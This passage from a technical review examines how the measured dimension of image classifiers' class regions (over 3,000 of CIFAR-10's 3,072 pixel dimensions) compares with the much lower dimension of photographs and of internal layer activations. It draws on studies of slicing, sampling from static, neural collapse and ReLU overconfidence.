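Fort and colleagues ran their main experiments on a ResNet-20, a convolutional network with 20 layers, trained to over 90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. All ten classes had a cutting dimension below 72, so fewer than 72 random patterns were enough to make the network classify a typical photograph of something else as, say, a truck with 50% confidence. The class regions therefore had more than 3,000 dimensions. A second ResNet with different initial weights gave consistent values for the same classes. Class regions in a small four-layer network, a WideResNet (a ResNet with more units in each layer) and a Vision Transformer, which has a very different architecture, also had dimensions close to the maximum.

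The type of slice made little difference. When each slider changed a single pixel value instead of a pattern across the whole image, the cutting dimension rose by only a small fraction of 3,072. The difference vanished once each slider changed a few values. *Universality laws for randomized dimension reduction, with applications* proves a related result, that the threshold for convex sets is the same for a wide range of random matrices, including ones in which most entries are zero.

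The dimension depended on how the network was trained. Fort and colleagues trained ResNets on between 250 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, in each case until the network labelled every training image correctly. For all ten classes, more training images gave a smaller cutting dimension and a larger region. Adding altered copies of the images continued the trend. With the smallest training sets, the regions had far fewer dimensions than pixel space. Fort and colleagues suggest that extra images connect parts of the region that were previously separate.

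Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels also had smaller regions. Such a network can memorise all its training images but does no better than chance on new ones. During normal training, confident images became very hard to find in the slices early on, and the dimension of the regions rose only towards the end.

Wider networks had larger regions. The relevant appendix opens by stating that wider networks have lower dimensions, but this is evidently a slip, because it contradicts the text, the plots and the rest of the appendix.

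They trained WideResNets of 11 widths, from 15 random starts each, and tested them on images with added noise and on a standard set of 15 kinds of corruption. Networks with larger class regions lost less accuracy. The evidence for noise covers only two classes because the searches took a lot of computation. Width may explain part of the correlation, since wider networks have larger regions and tend to be more accurate anyway. For adversarial attacks, as opposed to random corruption, Salvatore and colleagues report the opposite correlation, which a later section discusses.

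Ensembles are the exception to the link between accuracy and dimension. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several independently trained networks, which usually makes it more accurate than any one of them. But ensembles of more networks had smaller class regions, and for small ensembles the cutting dimension grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks.

Fort and colleagues use the rule for flat sets to explain why an ensemble's class region has fewer dimensions than a single network's. If one network's region lacks 30 of the 3,072 dimensions and another's lacks a different 30, their overlap lacks 60. An image needs a high score from most of the networks to get a high average, so the ensemble's region behaves like an overlap. A large class region therefore cannot be the cause of a network's accuracy, even though the two often go together.

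*Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) measures the surface between class regions instead of the regions themselves. This surface has one dimension fewer than pixel space in every network, so the paper estimates its area. The researchers sample points and use a fast adversarial attack to test whether a boundary lies within a small fixed distance of each one. The share of points near a boundary is roughly proportional to the boundary's area. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the more accurate convolutional networks had smaller boundaries. The relationship was less stable for fully connected networks, which do not use the layout of the pixels. The convolutional result fits the idea that better training joins up the pieces of a region, because fewer separate pieces usually have less surface.

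### Climbing from random static

The method of Salvatore and colleagues samples the class region without using slices. Each sample starts as an image of uniform random static. The algorithm moves the image a small step in the direction that most steeply increases the logarithm of the network's confidence in the target class, then sets any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. It repeats this until the confidence passes 90%, and the resulting image counts as a sample of the class region. Some networks needed Adam, momentum or added noise to reach 90%, and for two combinations of network and class the search never succeeded.

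With enough samples, the usual estimators apply. For a WideResNet with 94.78% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, the samples of a class had a PR of about 3,060 and a 2NN dimension of at least 500, which was still rising with the number of samples. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a confidence threshold of 80%, only the PR was calculated. It exceeded 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for all nine classes tested.

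They also examined CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. CLIP has no fixed classes, but it can score the similarity between any image and any text. They defined the region for a text as the set of images that score at least 0.6 against it. This threshold is high. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against a short description such as "an image of a cat", and static scores about 0.25, so a typical photograph of a bedroom would be outside CLIP's region for "a photo of a bedroom".

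For full-size images, the samples for text descriptions had a PR above 135,000 and a 2NN dimension of at least 3,450. A string of random letters gave the same results within statistical error. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, which were enlarged before being shown to CLIP, the PR was 2,650 for "a photo of a cat" and 2,652 for "a photo of a truck".

### The same estimates for pure static

All these samples began as static, so the natural comparison is with unaltered static. As the section on the participation ratio showed, N images of static with D pixel values have a measured PR of about DN/(D + N). According to the captions of the plots of estimate against sample count, the full sets in the CIFAR-10, CLIP and ImageNet experiments each contain one million samples. For that N, the formula gives 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet.

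We can make a similar prediction for 2NN. The squared distances from one image of static to the others average D/6, with a standard deviation of √(D/30). At CIFAR-10's size, the average is 512 and the standard deviation is about 10. The nearest of a million images is typically at a squared distance of about 464, which is 4.75 standard deviations below the average. Near that distance, the number of neighbours grows by a factor of e for every 2 units of squared distance. If the number grows as r^d, where r is the distance, then d is twice the squared distance divided by those 2 units, or about 460. The same calculation at ImageNet's size gives about 3,460.

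| Network and samples | Measure | Reported | A million images of static |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | PR | about 3,060 | 3,063 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2NN | at least 500 | about 460 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | PR | over 130,000 | 130,800 |
| CLIP, full-size images | PR | over 135,000 | 130,800 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 2NN | at least 3,450 | about 3,460 |
| CLIP, 32 by 32 pixels | PR | 2,650 | 3,063 |
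| CLIP, 32 by 32 pixels | 2NN | at least 412 | about 460 |

The estimates for the standard networks are almost the same as those for static. The CLIP figure of 135,000 is slightly too high for a million samples, because the PR of N independent samples cannot be much above DN/(D + N), whatever the samples look like. A PR of 135,000 would require at least 1.3 million samples. Only the figures for CLIP at 32 by 32 pixels are well below those for static. They suggest some real structure in the samples, unless far fewer than a million were used, since about 19,000 images of static would also have a PR of 2,650.

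The other measurements by Salvatore and colleagues also suggest that the samples stay close to the static they started from. The covariance eigenvalues of the samples from standard networks cluster around 0.1, while those of uniform static are all 1/12, or about 0.083. Like static, the samples have no more coarse structure than fine structure. They are slightly more intense, probably because the climb pushes some pixel values to 0 or 1. For the standard networks, the squared distance between the starting static and the finished sample was close to zero, while two random images of static are 512 apart on the same scale. Such a small change can hardly affect the PR, so the reported PR is essentially that of the starting images.

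This result means that almost every image of static has a visually indistinguishable neighbour that the network confidently classifies as a cat, and another that it confidently classifies as a truck. It also rules out some shapes for the cat region. For example, the region cannot lie within a flat slice of 500 dimensions. If it did, the PR of the samples could not exceed 500.

However, the PR does not measure the size of the region or the number of ways in which an image can vary within it. If the cat region consisted of tiny separate specks, scattered so densely that every image of static had one nearby, the samples would again be slightly altered static with a PR of about 3,060, even though the specks could fill a negligible fraction of the cube. The method also samples the region unevenly. Each climb stops as soon as the confidence passes the threshold, so all the samples lie just inside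 the region's edge, close to where the climbs began.

Starting the search elsewhere would probably give a very different figure for the same region. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs, but only to compare distances, and found the region slightly closer than it was from static. If a photograph of a dog needs only an invisible change to be classified as a cat, then thousands of photographs altered this way will have roughly the same PR as the originals, which is about 10 for a single class and probably not much more for a mixture of classes. The estimated dimension of the same cat region would then be about 10 or about 3,060, depending on where the search began. Similarly, CLIP's equal figures for a bedroom and for random letters do not show that the two regions are equally large, because any text whose region comes close to all static images would give the same PR.

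### Regions that lie further from static

The sampling method is more informative when the climb is long, because the samples then depend much more on the network than on the starting image. In networks trained to resist adversarial examples, the squared distance from static to the region rose to about 600, more than that between two images of static. The PR of the samples from these networks was far lower, about 250 on average over the classes for the most robust networks, with a 2NN dimension of about 150. The PR had levelled off well before a million samples, so the number of samples no longer limited it.

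The PR also varied between classes in the same network. In one network of moderate robustness, it ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. In one of the most robust networks, it was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer. Some samples from these three regions looked recognisably like the animals.

These lower figures still describe only the images that gradient ascent reaches. If it pulls many different images of static towards similar pictures of a deer, the samples will have a low PR, even if the region contains many other confident images that the climbs rarely reach. A PR of 80 is therefore compatible with a much larger region. Slicing the same robust networks would be a useful check, because a search that starts from a photograph and uses a limited number of sliders would probably end at different images.

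## The dimension of images inside the network's layers

Each layer of a network turns an image into a new list of numbers, its *activations*, with one number for each unit in the layer. If 5,000 photographs of cats pass through the network, every layer produces a cloud of 5,000 points in a space with one axis per unit. The *layer dimension* is the dimension of this cloud. The cloud depends on the network, as does the class region, which contains every input that the network accepts as, say, a cat. But the cloud comes only from photographs, while the class region may also contain static and other odd inputs.

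The layer dimension is usually far below the number of units. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, estimated 16 dimensions for a face-recognition network and 19 for a ResNet, using layers with 512 activations each. They trained another network to compress the activations into that many numbers. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 83.4% with 512 numbers to 77.0% with 19, so either 19 is somewhat too low or the compression was imperfect. *Twins* (2026) reports a 2NN estimate of about 15 for the 768 activations of SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learned to match images with text.

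### The rise and fall across layers

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) used 2NN to estimate the dimension from the first layers to the last in 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families. They made a separate estimate for each of the seven largest classes, using 500 images per class, and averaged the results. The dimension typically rose in the early layers and then fell. In the VGG and ResNet networks it peaked at 100 to 120, between 20% and 40% of the way through the network. The rise was smaller in AlexNet.

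In the output layer, which has one score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the dimension was often about 10. Ansuini and colleagues note that d yes-or-no digits can label at most 2^d classes, and 2^10 is 1,024. This explains the figure only if each dimension carries a single yes-or-no distinction. In principle, a single continuous value could encode any number of classes.

In the last hidden layer, just before the output, the dimension estimated from about 2,000 training images from all the classes ranged from 12 for ResNet-152 to 25 for AlexNet. Networks with a lower dimension tended to make fewer mistakes on test images. The correlation between the dimension and the top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses, was 0.94.

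Two control experiments suggest that the fall comes from learning something general. In an untrained VGG-16, the dimension stayed almost constant across the layers. In a small network that memorised randomly shuffled labels for handwritten digits, it rose in the second half of the layers and nearly reached the number of output units. But when a VGG-16 learned CIFAR-10, the dimension of its last hidden layer dropped at first and then slowly rose without much overfitting, so this dimension is not a reliable gauge of generalisation during training.

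Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, looked for the same pattern in other kinds of images. They trained six VGG and ResNet networks to separate two classes at a time, with 1,750 training images, and estimated the dimension inside the layers using the maximum-likelihood estimator with 20 neighbours. The table gives the peak for each dataset, averaged over the networks. Relative depth runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output.

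| Images | Peak layer dimension | Relative depth of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 39 ± 4 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 ± 9 | 0.65 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 26 ± 6 | 0.77 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 14 ± 3 | 0.47 |
| Seven sets of medical scans, average | 21 ± 8 | 0.35 |

The dimension peaked earlier for medical scans, and for prostate scans it peaked almost immediately, at 6. Konz and Mazurowski suggest that diagnosis relies on less abstract features, which a network can extract in fewer layers, but they did not test this directly.

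The dimension for ImageNet peaks at 39 here, compared with 100 to 120 in the 2019 study. The two studies used different estimators, and the 2019 networks were trained on 1,000 classes and far more images. A layer's dimension therefore depends on more than the photographs.

### Can a layer add dimensions?

The measured rise conflicts with a simple theorem, which *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* applies to networks. If a layer stretches distances by at most a factor L, it cannot raise the dimension of the images. All images within r/L of a given photograph before the layer end up within r of it afterwards. If the images have d dimensions before the layer, the share of them within r afterwards is therefore at least proportional to r^d. If they had a higher dimension d′ afterwards, that share would be proportional to r^d′, which is smaller than r^d when r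 is small, contradicting the lower bound.

Nearly all common layers satisfy the condition. The attention layers of transformers satisfy it only when input values are bounded, as pixel values are. The theorem also holds if each class lies on its own manifold, and in the paper the estimates for single ImageNet classes rise too.

The most likely explanation is that the estimate for the pixels is too low. Ansuini and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by adding a random amount of brightness to each image, the same for all its pixels. This stretched the set greatly in one direction, so an image's nearest neighbours were mostly images with nearly the same added brightness, whatever digit they showed, and the 2NN estimate for the pixels dropped from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these images still reached about 98% accuracy. The estimated dimension rose and then fell across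 its layers, whereas for the original digits it had not risen. The early layers presumably removed the brightness differences, so the estimate reflected the other directions again.

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives the same explanation, and in its experiments with artificial data the dimension only fell with depth. The explanation would also account for Konz and Mazurowski's finding that, across their datasets, the peak layer dimension was roughly double the estimate for the pixels, with a correlation of 0.89. They suggest that a network does not need to compress the images to the fewest possible dimensions. But by the theorem the true dimension cannot double, and Huang and colleagues' koala estimates also rose by half or more when they equalised brightness and contrast.

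*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* concludes that the estimates do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms. This is correct for the strict dimension, which depends on arbitrarily small distances. The estimates can still describe how many directions matter at the distance between neighbouring images, and a layer can raise that number by shrinking a dominant direction. For the last hidden layer, the theorem and the measurements agree. In their other 2024 paper, Konz and Mazurowski derive that the dimension of the data is an approximate upper limit on the dimension of that layer, and their measurements support this.

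### Straight and curved measures of the same activations

Ansuini and colleagues also found that it took about 200 principal components to reach 90% of the variance in the last hidden layer of VGG-16, while 2NN estimated a dimension of about 18. They then ran 2NN on points drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations. The estimate for these points was far higher and kept rising as they added points, while the estimate for the real activations stayed stable. The covariance spectrum therefore does not explain the low estimate, and they concluded that the activations lie on a curved set.

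By the limit given earlier, a count of 200 means that the participation ratio (PR) of these activations is at most 200 / 0.9², or about 247, so it could be above or below 18.

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* compares nearest-neighbour estimates with the entropy of the covariance shares. The exponential of this entropy is the member of the PR's family with a = 1. The entropy and the 2NN estimate followed very similar patterns across the layers of convolutional networks, a Vision Transformer and two versions of DINOv3, a recent network that learned from images without labels. The spread of variance over straight directions thus seems to explain much of the shape of the 2NN curve, though not its level.

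The two studies do not fully agree. In VGG-16, the component count had much the same profile before and after training, while the 2NN profile changed completely. One possible reason for the disagreement is that a 90% count depends heavily on low-variance directions, which the entropy weights less.

Dimension estimates from small samples of activations can also be misleading. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested its estimators on spheres of dimension 1 to 8 in a 32-dimensional space, using 500 points and a little noise to match its own activation measurements. 2NN overestimated the dimension by a factor of 2 to 18, giving 18.7 for a circle, and the PR missed the curved structure. The paper therefore draws no conclusions from its dimension estimates. Noise probably explains most of the error for the circle. If the circle's radius is 1, neighbouring points are about 0.013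 apart along it, while noise of 0.05 in each of 32 directions moves a point by about 0.28.

### Neural collapse

The last hidden layer can become much simpler if training continues after the network labels every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of convolutional network on seven image datasets in this way. They found a pattern that they call *neural collapse*:

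- The activations of the training images in each class contract towards a single point, the class mean.
- The class means move to equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between them that are as wide as possible.
- The weights that the output layer uses for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's decision becomes equivalent to choosing the class with the nearest mean.

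With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle, and with four, a regular tetrahedron. In general, C class means span C − 1 dimensions, because their deviations from the common centre add up to zero, so any one follows from the others. For CIFAR-10, the means span nine dimensions, and any two are about 96 degrees apart as seen from the centre (cosine −1/9). The variance is the same in all nine dimensions, so the rank, the PR and the effective rank of a fully collapsed layer are all 9.

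To measure how far the classes have contracted, Papyan and colleagues use the ratio

tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C

Here Σ_W is the average covariance of the activations around their own class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the common centre, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The plus sign marks an inverse taken only over the directions spanned by the class means. If the images of each class have variance w along each of the nine directions and the means have variance b, the ratio is 0.9 w/b. The ratio ignores scatter in all other directions, so it can be close to zero while the images of a class still vary in ways that do not affect the network's decision.

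Nearest-neighbour estimates can miss the collapse. Suppose the ten class means are in their final positions and the images of each class scatter equally in 500 other directions, with a total variance one tenth of that between the means. The PR is then about 10.9. With 5,000 images per class, an image's nearest neighbours all belong to its own class, so 2NN measures only the scatter and gives a value over 100. If the scatter shrinks to a thousandth of its size, the PR falls to 9, but the 2NN estimate does not change because it uses only ratios of distances.

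Real networks can show a similar divergence. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10. In the last hidden layer, the collapse ratio fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000, while a topological measure of within-class variability rose. Both can happen if each class shrinks relative to the gaps between classes but becomes more intricate in shape.

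### Test images and larger models

Papyan and colleagues measured the contraction on training images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) repeated the measurement on test images. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the scatter of the training images fell towards zero, but that of the test images did not. The test images did not gather at ten points even when images were allowed to gather at the wrong class's point.

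Test images could not all reach the mean of their correct class. The ResNet that Papyan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 labelled 89.4% of test images correctly at the end of training. Since the collapsed network assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean, most of the other 10.6% must have been closer to the mean of a wrong class.

More training data narrows the gap in scatter between training and test images. When Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the test images scattered less and the training images scattered more. They stopped every network at the same small training loss, so the increase for training images might vanish with longer training. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves an upper limit on the difference in scatter between training and new images. The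 limit shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training images per class.

Earlier layers contract less than later ones. In a small network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer contracted first and most, and the first hidden layer contracted least.

Contraction also discards information. In one experiment, networks were trained to separate only animals from vehicles and then retrained on the individual classes. Networks that had contracted more did worse on the second task. If every new image landed on one of two points, a classifier using those activations could get at most 20% of them right on ten equally common classes.

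Collapse is weaker on harder tasks and with ordinary training schedules. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in the 2020 experiments the ratio of scatter within classes to scatter between them ended at about 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for a subset of ImageNet. In its own ImageNet experiments, the spread of a class averaged about a third of the length of its mean.

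The 2NN values of 12 to 25 for ImageNet networks also suggest incomplete collapse. Those samples had only about two images per class, so many nearest neighbours must have come from other classes. If all 1,000 class means were equally far apart, an image's first and second neighbours from other classes would be at almost the same distance, and the estimate would be much higher. So similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, probably still lay close together.

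*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse after training a ResNet-50 on two photograph datasets and the language model BERT on two text datasets, each for the usual number of steps. The collapse ratios for training and held-out examples were within a factor of ten of each other. A small Vision Transformer came closer to collapse in *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), where its ratio had levelled off at 0.015 to 0.021 after 800 passes through the handwritten digits. Large models often train for less than one pass through their data, as Hui and colleagues note, so they never reach the stage at which collapse occurs.

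Full collapse is therefore a limiting case, which small networks approach on their own training images after long training. On CIFAR-10, such a network gathers 5,000 photographs of cats around one point, and all ten classes together span only nine directions. In pixel space, the region that such a network labels "cat" has a measured dimension of more than 3,000 out of 3,072. The two figures are compatible because the first describes where the network maps photographs, while the second describes the set of all inputs it labels "cat", including those that are not photographs.

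## Why the figures lie so far apart

For the photographs of one CIFAR-10 class, most of the measures above give a dimension between about 4 and 100. The region that a trained network assigns to the same class has a measured dimension of 3,000 or more. This difference has several causes, some of which would remain even if the network labelled every photograph correctly.

### Every open set has all the dimensions

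Softmax confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so every image in a class region has some margin around it. For example, suppose that the log-odds of "cat", ln(p/(1−p)), change by at most 10 per unit of distance in pixel space. The log-odds are 2.94 at a confidence of 95% and 2.20 at 90%, so every image within 0.07 of one with 95% confidence is also in the 90% cat region.

Mathematicians call a set with such margins open. Any non-empty open set in pixel space has an ordinary dimension of 3,072, so no training method can give a class region a lower dimension. A finite set of photographs has no margins, and its ordinary dimension is 0. If photographs are samples from a smooth manifold, that manifold has a dimension d below 3,072 and also has no margins in pixel space.

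The same argument applies to people. Salvatore and colleagues compare a network's region with natural images, which they treat as the human counterpart. But someone who recognises a cat in a photograph will still recognise it after each pixel value changes by up to 8/255, the usual limit in tests of adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10. The altered copies fill a small 3,072-dimensional cube, so the set of images that people would call a cat also has an ordinary dimension of 3,072.

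This accounts for the whole gap in ordinary dimension, but not for any gap in extent. A sheet of paper is three-dimensional but extends much further in two directions than in the third. The measured figure of 3,000 reflects extent, so it needs other explanations.

### One condition on 3,072 numbers

The simplest classifier separates two classes, say cats and dogs, with a weighted sum of the pixel values:

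s(x) = w·x + b, p(cat | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x)))

The confidence in "cat" exceeds 90% when s(x) is above ln 9, or about 2.2. The cat region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If we start from a photograph of a dog and move in a random direction v, the score changes at a constant rate, w·v. This rate is almost never zero, so a random line through the photograph almost always enters the cat region if we follow it far enough forwards or backwards. The cutting dimension is therefore 1, and the reported dimension is D − 1, or 3,071.

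This argument does not involve the photographs, so the region's figure would still be 3,071 if they filled 20 dimensions or if there were only two photographs.

The same argument applies to any classifier that uses only r weighted sums of the pixel values. Changing the image in the other 3,072 − r directions does not affect the output, so each class region extends indefinitely in those directions. On a random r-dimensional slice, the r sums can take any combination of values, so the cutting dimension is at most r, however complicated the rule that turns the sums into a label.

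One such classifier is the network in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that learned CIFAR-10 from only the first 16 principal components, so its training data had 16 dimensions. If we apply it to full images by first projecting them onto those components, every class it can predict with confidence has a region of at least 3,056 dimensions.

Low-dimensional data are thus compatible with high-dimensional class regions. Photographs have a low dimension because they follow thousands of approximate regularities, such as neighbouring pixels having similar values. A classifier's class region has a high dimension when the label depends on few of these regularities.

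The argument is weaker inside the cube of valid images, where lines have finite length. If the wall is at a distance L from the starting photograph, the nearest point of the wall within a random d-dimensional slice is typically about L√(D/d) away. For L = 1, this is 55 for a line, 17.5 for ten dimensions and 6.5 for 72. These are average pixel changes of 1.0, 0.32 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. A line would leave the cube long before reaching the wall, but a slice with a few dozen dimensions would often reach it inside the cube. Even a linear classifier could therefore have a cutting dimension in the dozens if pixel values had to stay valid. The cutting dimensions that Fort and colleagues found, all below 72, are close to what a simple rule would give.

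### Nine free numbers

A CIFAR-10 network returns ten probabilities that add up to 1, so only nine of them are free. An image must meet nine conditions to give exactly the same probabilities as a certain photograph. Each condition normally removes one dimension, just as fixing a ship's latitude leaves only its longitude to vary. The set of images with the same output should therefore have dimension 3,072 − 9 = 3,063.

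"Normally" here assumes that the network is differentiable near the photograph and that small changes to the image can vary the nine numbers independently. Under these conditions, the implicit function theorem guarantees a smooth surface with exactly 3,063 dimensions around that photograph.

Many networks are not differentiable everywhere because they use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) describes how such a network divides pixel space into finitely many flat-sided pieces. Within each piece, the scores are a linear function of the image plus a constant. Images in the same piece that share an output therefore form a flat set of at least 3,063 dimensions, and more if the nine numbers do not vary independently there.

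Continuity alone gives a weaker result. By a theorem of Witold Hurewicz, any continuous function from the 3,072-dimensional cube to nine numbers has at least one output whose matching inputs form a set of dimension 3,063 or more.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a network in which no such assumptions are necessary. It converts an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, and every step is reversible. The first 1,000 numbers are the scores for the ImageNet classes, and the rest do not affect the classification. The network's error on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of an ordinary ResNet-18.

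Because the network can be run backwards, we can take the 1,000 scores from one photograph and the remaining output numbers from a second, and compute the image that produces both. The resulting images looked like the second photograph but had exactly the scores of the first. For images with 150,528 pixel values, the set of inputs with any given scores has exactly 149,528 dimensions. Jacobsen and colleagues also attacked an ordinary ResNet-152 by gradually adjusting one image until its scores approached those of another, and found the same failure.

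The count also connects the class regions to the layers inside the network. Under neural collapse, the training images of all ten classes span only nine directions in the last hidden layer. If the map from the 3,072 pixel values to that layer were linear and reached only those nine directions, the inputs that share an output would form a set of 3,063 dimensions. The low figure for the layers and the high figure for pixel space would then add up to 3,072. Real networks are not linear, and collapse describes only where the network sends the training images. But the number of outputs limits the number of conditions whether or not the layers have collapsed.

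Fort and colleagues also applied their slices to ties between classes, including the images to which a network assigns all ten classes a probability of 10%. Each additional class in a tie imposes one more condition, so we should expect the set of tied images to have 3,071 dimensions for two classes and 3,063 for ten.

However, counting conditions does not determine how easily a random slice hits a region. The surface of a tiny 3,064-dimensional ball has 3,063 dimensions, but a random slice will almost always miss it. Networks trained on 250 images or on shuffled labels also return nine free numbers, yet Fort and colleagues found that their regions had lower dimensions. The count makes a figure near 3,063 unsurprising for a smoothly varying network, but whether a particular network's regions are also broad depends on its training.

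### No option for "none of these"

An ordinary ten-class classifier gives every image a most likely class, even random static. Apart from ties, which normally take up no volume, the ten classes divide all of pixel space between them. In any part of that space, such as the whole cube or a ball around one photograph, at least one class takes up a tenth or more of the volume.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, point out that training teaches such classifiers to tell object classes apart, but not necessarily to tell objects from arbitrary non-objects. A person who had to give every image of static one of the ten labels would also divide pixel space among those labels.

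In a high-dimensional cube, a set with a tenth of the volume is close to nearly everything. If a set takes up a share a of the cube, the share of the cube within a distance ε of that set is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + ε√(2π))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. For a = 0.1, this reaches 90% at ε = 1.02, while two random images of static are typically 22.6 apart. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula. Static images are further apart in larger cubes, so the same distance becomes relatively smaller. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, review a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues that rests on the same kind of geometry, and extend such reasoning to a target class of any size.

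Whatever the network has learned, there must therefore be at least one class such that almost every static image is a short distance from an image for which that class is the most likely. This partly explains why Salvatore and colleagues' samples could stay so close to static and keep its participation ratio of about 3,060.

The tiling does not directly apply to regions where the network's confidence is above 90%, or even 50%. A network could give all ten classes a probability of about 10% on every image of static and still classify photographs with confidence. Its ten most-likely-class regions would tile the cube, but its confident regions could be arbitrarily small.

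The formula does show that a confident region can be close to most static images even if its volume is tiny. If the region takes up one part in 10^17 of the cube, 90% of static images are still within 3.9 of it. Their squared distance from the region is at most about 15, compared with 512 between two static images.

The formula assumes images are spread evenly over the cube, so it cannot be used to calculate how close a photograph is to a region. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank photographs to a range of sizes and found that each class took up an exponentially smaller part of the cube as the resolution rose. The assumption is therefore less accurate for photographs at higher resolutions.

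*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class for "none of these" and proves that the network then cannot become arbitrarily confident in the original classes far from the data. In ReLU networks, the extra class comes to dominate there. The ten original classes no longer have to cover the whole cube, so none of them has to be large.

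### What training leaves free

Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its output on the training photographs. On other inputs, the output depends on the architecture, the random starting weights, and whatever carries over from those photographs.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove this for a simple case. Their network has one hidden layer, and all the training images lie in a flat subspace of, say, 20 dimensions. Each training step adds a combination of training images to a hidden unit's weights, so the weights change only within the subspace and keep their random starting values along the 3,052 directions perpendicular to it.

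The output still depends on those weights. If the images lie in D − ℓ dimensions and k of the m hidden units are active for an image, the slope of the output at right angles to the subspace is, with high probability, at least

√(kℓ / (2mD))

For ℓ = 3,052 and half of the units active, this is about 0.5. If the slope stayed constant, an image with a score of 5 would cross the boundary after a move of at most 10. Under the theory's scaling, a typical image has a length of about 55.

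Melamed and colleagues also prove that moving along a single direction perpendicular to the subspace can change the label of every image in it. Their proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²D), which allows at most eight hidden units for images the size of those in CIFAR-10. They attribute this condition to their method of proof. Their result about the slope has no such limit.

The leftover slope comes from the starting weights, so smaller starting weights reduce it. A penalty on large weights does too, because it shrinks the untrained components at every step. In a test with a three-layer network and handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights in the first layer moved the decision boundary further from the images in directions at right angles to the data, but made almost no difference within the 32 dimensions.

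Photographs do not lie in a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues report that 98 components account for 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10, and 216 account for 95%. The other 2,856 components account for the remaining 5%, so training adjusts the weights along them, though only weakly. Whether the result extends to curved manifolds is an open problem.

*How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates a more general theorem from Anders and colleagues (2020). On any smooth manifold of lower dimension than the surrounding space, we can add to a network a function that is zero on the manifold but has almost any slope we choose at right angles to it. If photographs lie on such a manifold, the network's output on them would stay the same, while its behaviour just beside them could be completely different. So the network's outputs on the data don't determine these slopes, even in principle. The paper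 notes that the optimisation process and limited capacity constrain the slopes of trained networks, and its experiments found that these slopes carry a lot of information.

Far from the data, the architecture can determine the output. Hein and colleagues prove that if we multiply all the pixel values of almost any image by a large enough number, a ReLU network becomes arbitrarily confident in some class. This happens because a ray from the origin eventually enters one of the flat-sided pieces and never leaves it. From then on, the ten scores change at constant but different rates, so the gaps between them grow without limit. The theorem assumes only that no two scores have identical weights within a piece. In radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near particular training images, the probabilities instead approach 10% for each of ten classes as the image moves away from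 the data.

The theorem does not apply to valid images, because multiplication soon pushes pixel values above 1. Hein and colleagues had to multiply static by a median factor of 8.1 before a standard CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence. But when they brought the multiplied images back into the cube, the network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of them.

They also tried to remove the confidence by training. Half of each training batch was noise images, on which the network was trained to give every class the same probability. In a stricter version, they first altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, changing pixel values by up to 0.3. The table gives the average confidence in the most likely class for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

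| Images | Standard training | With noise | With altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
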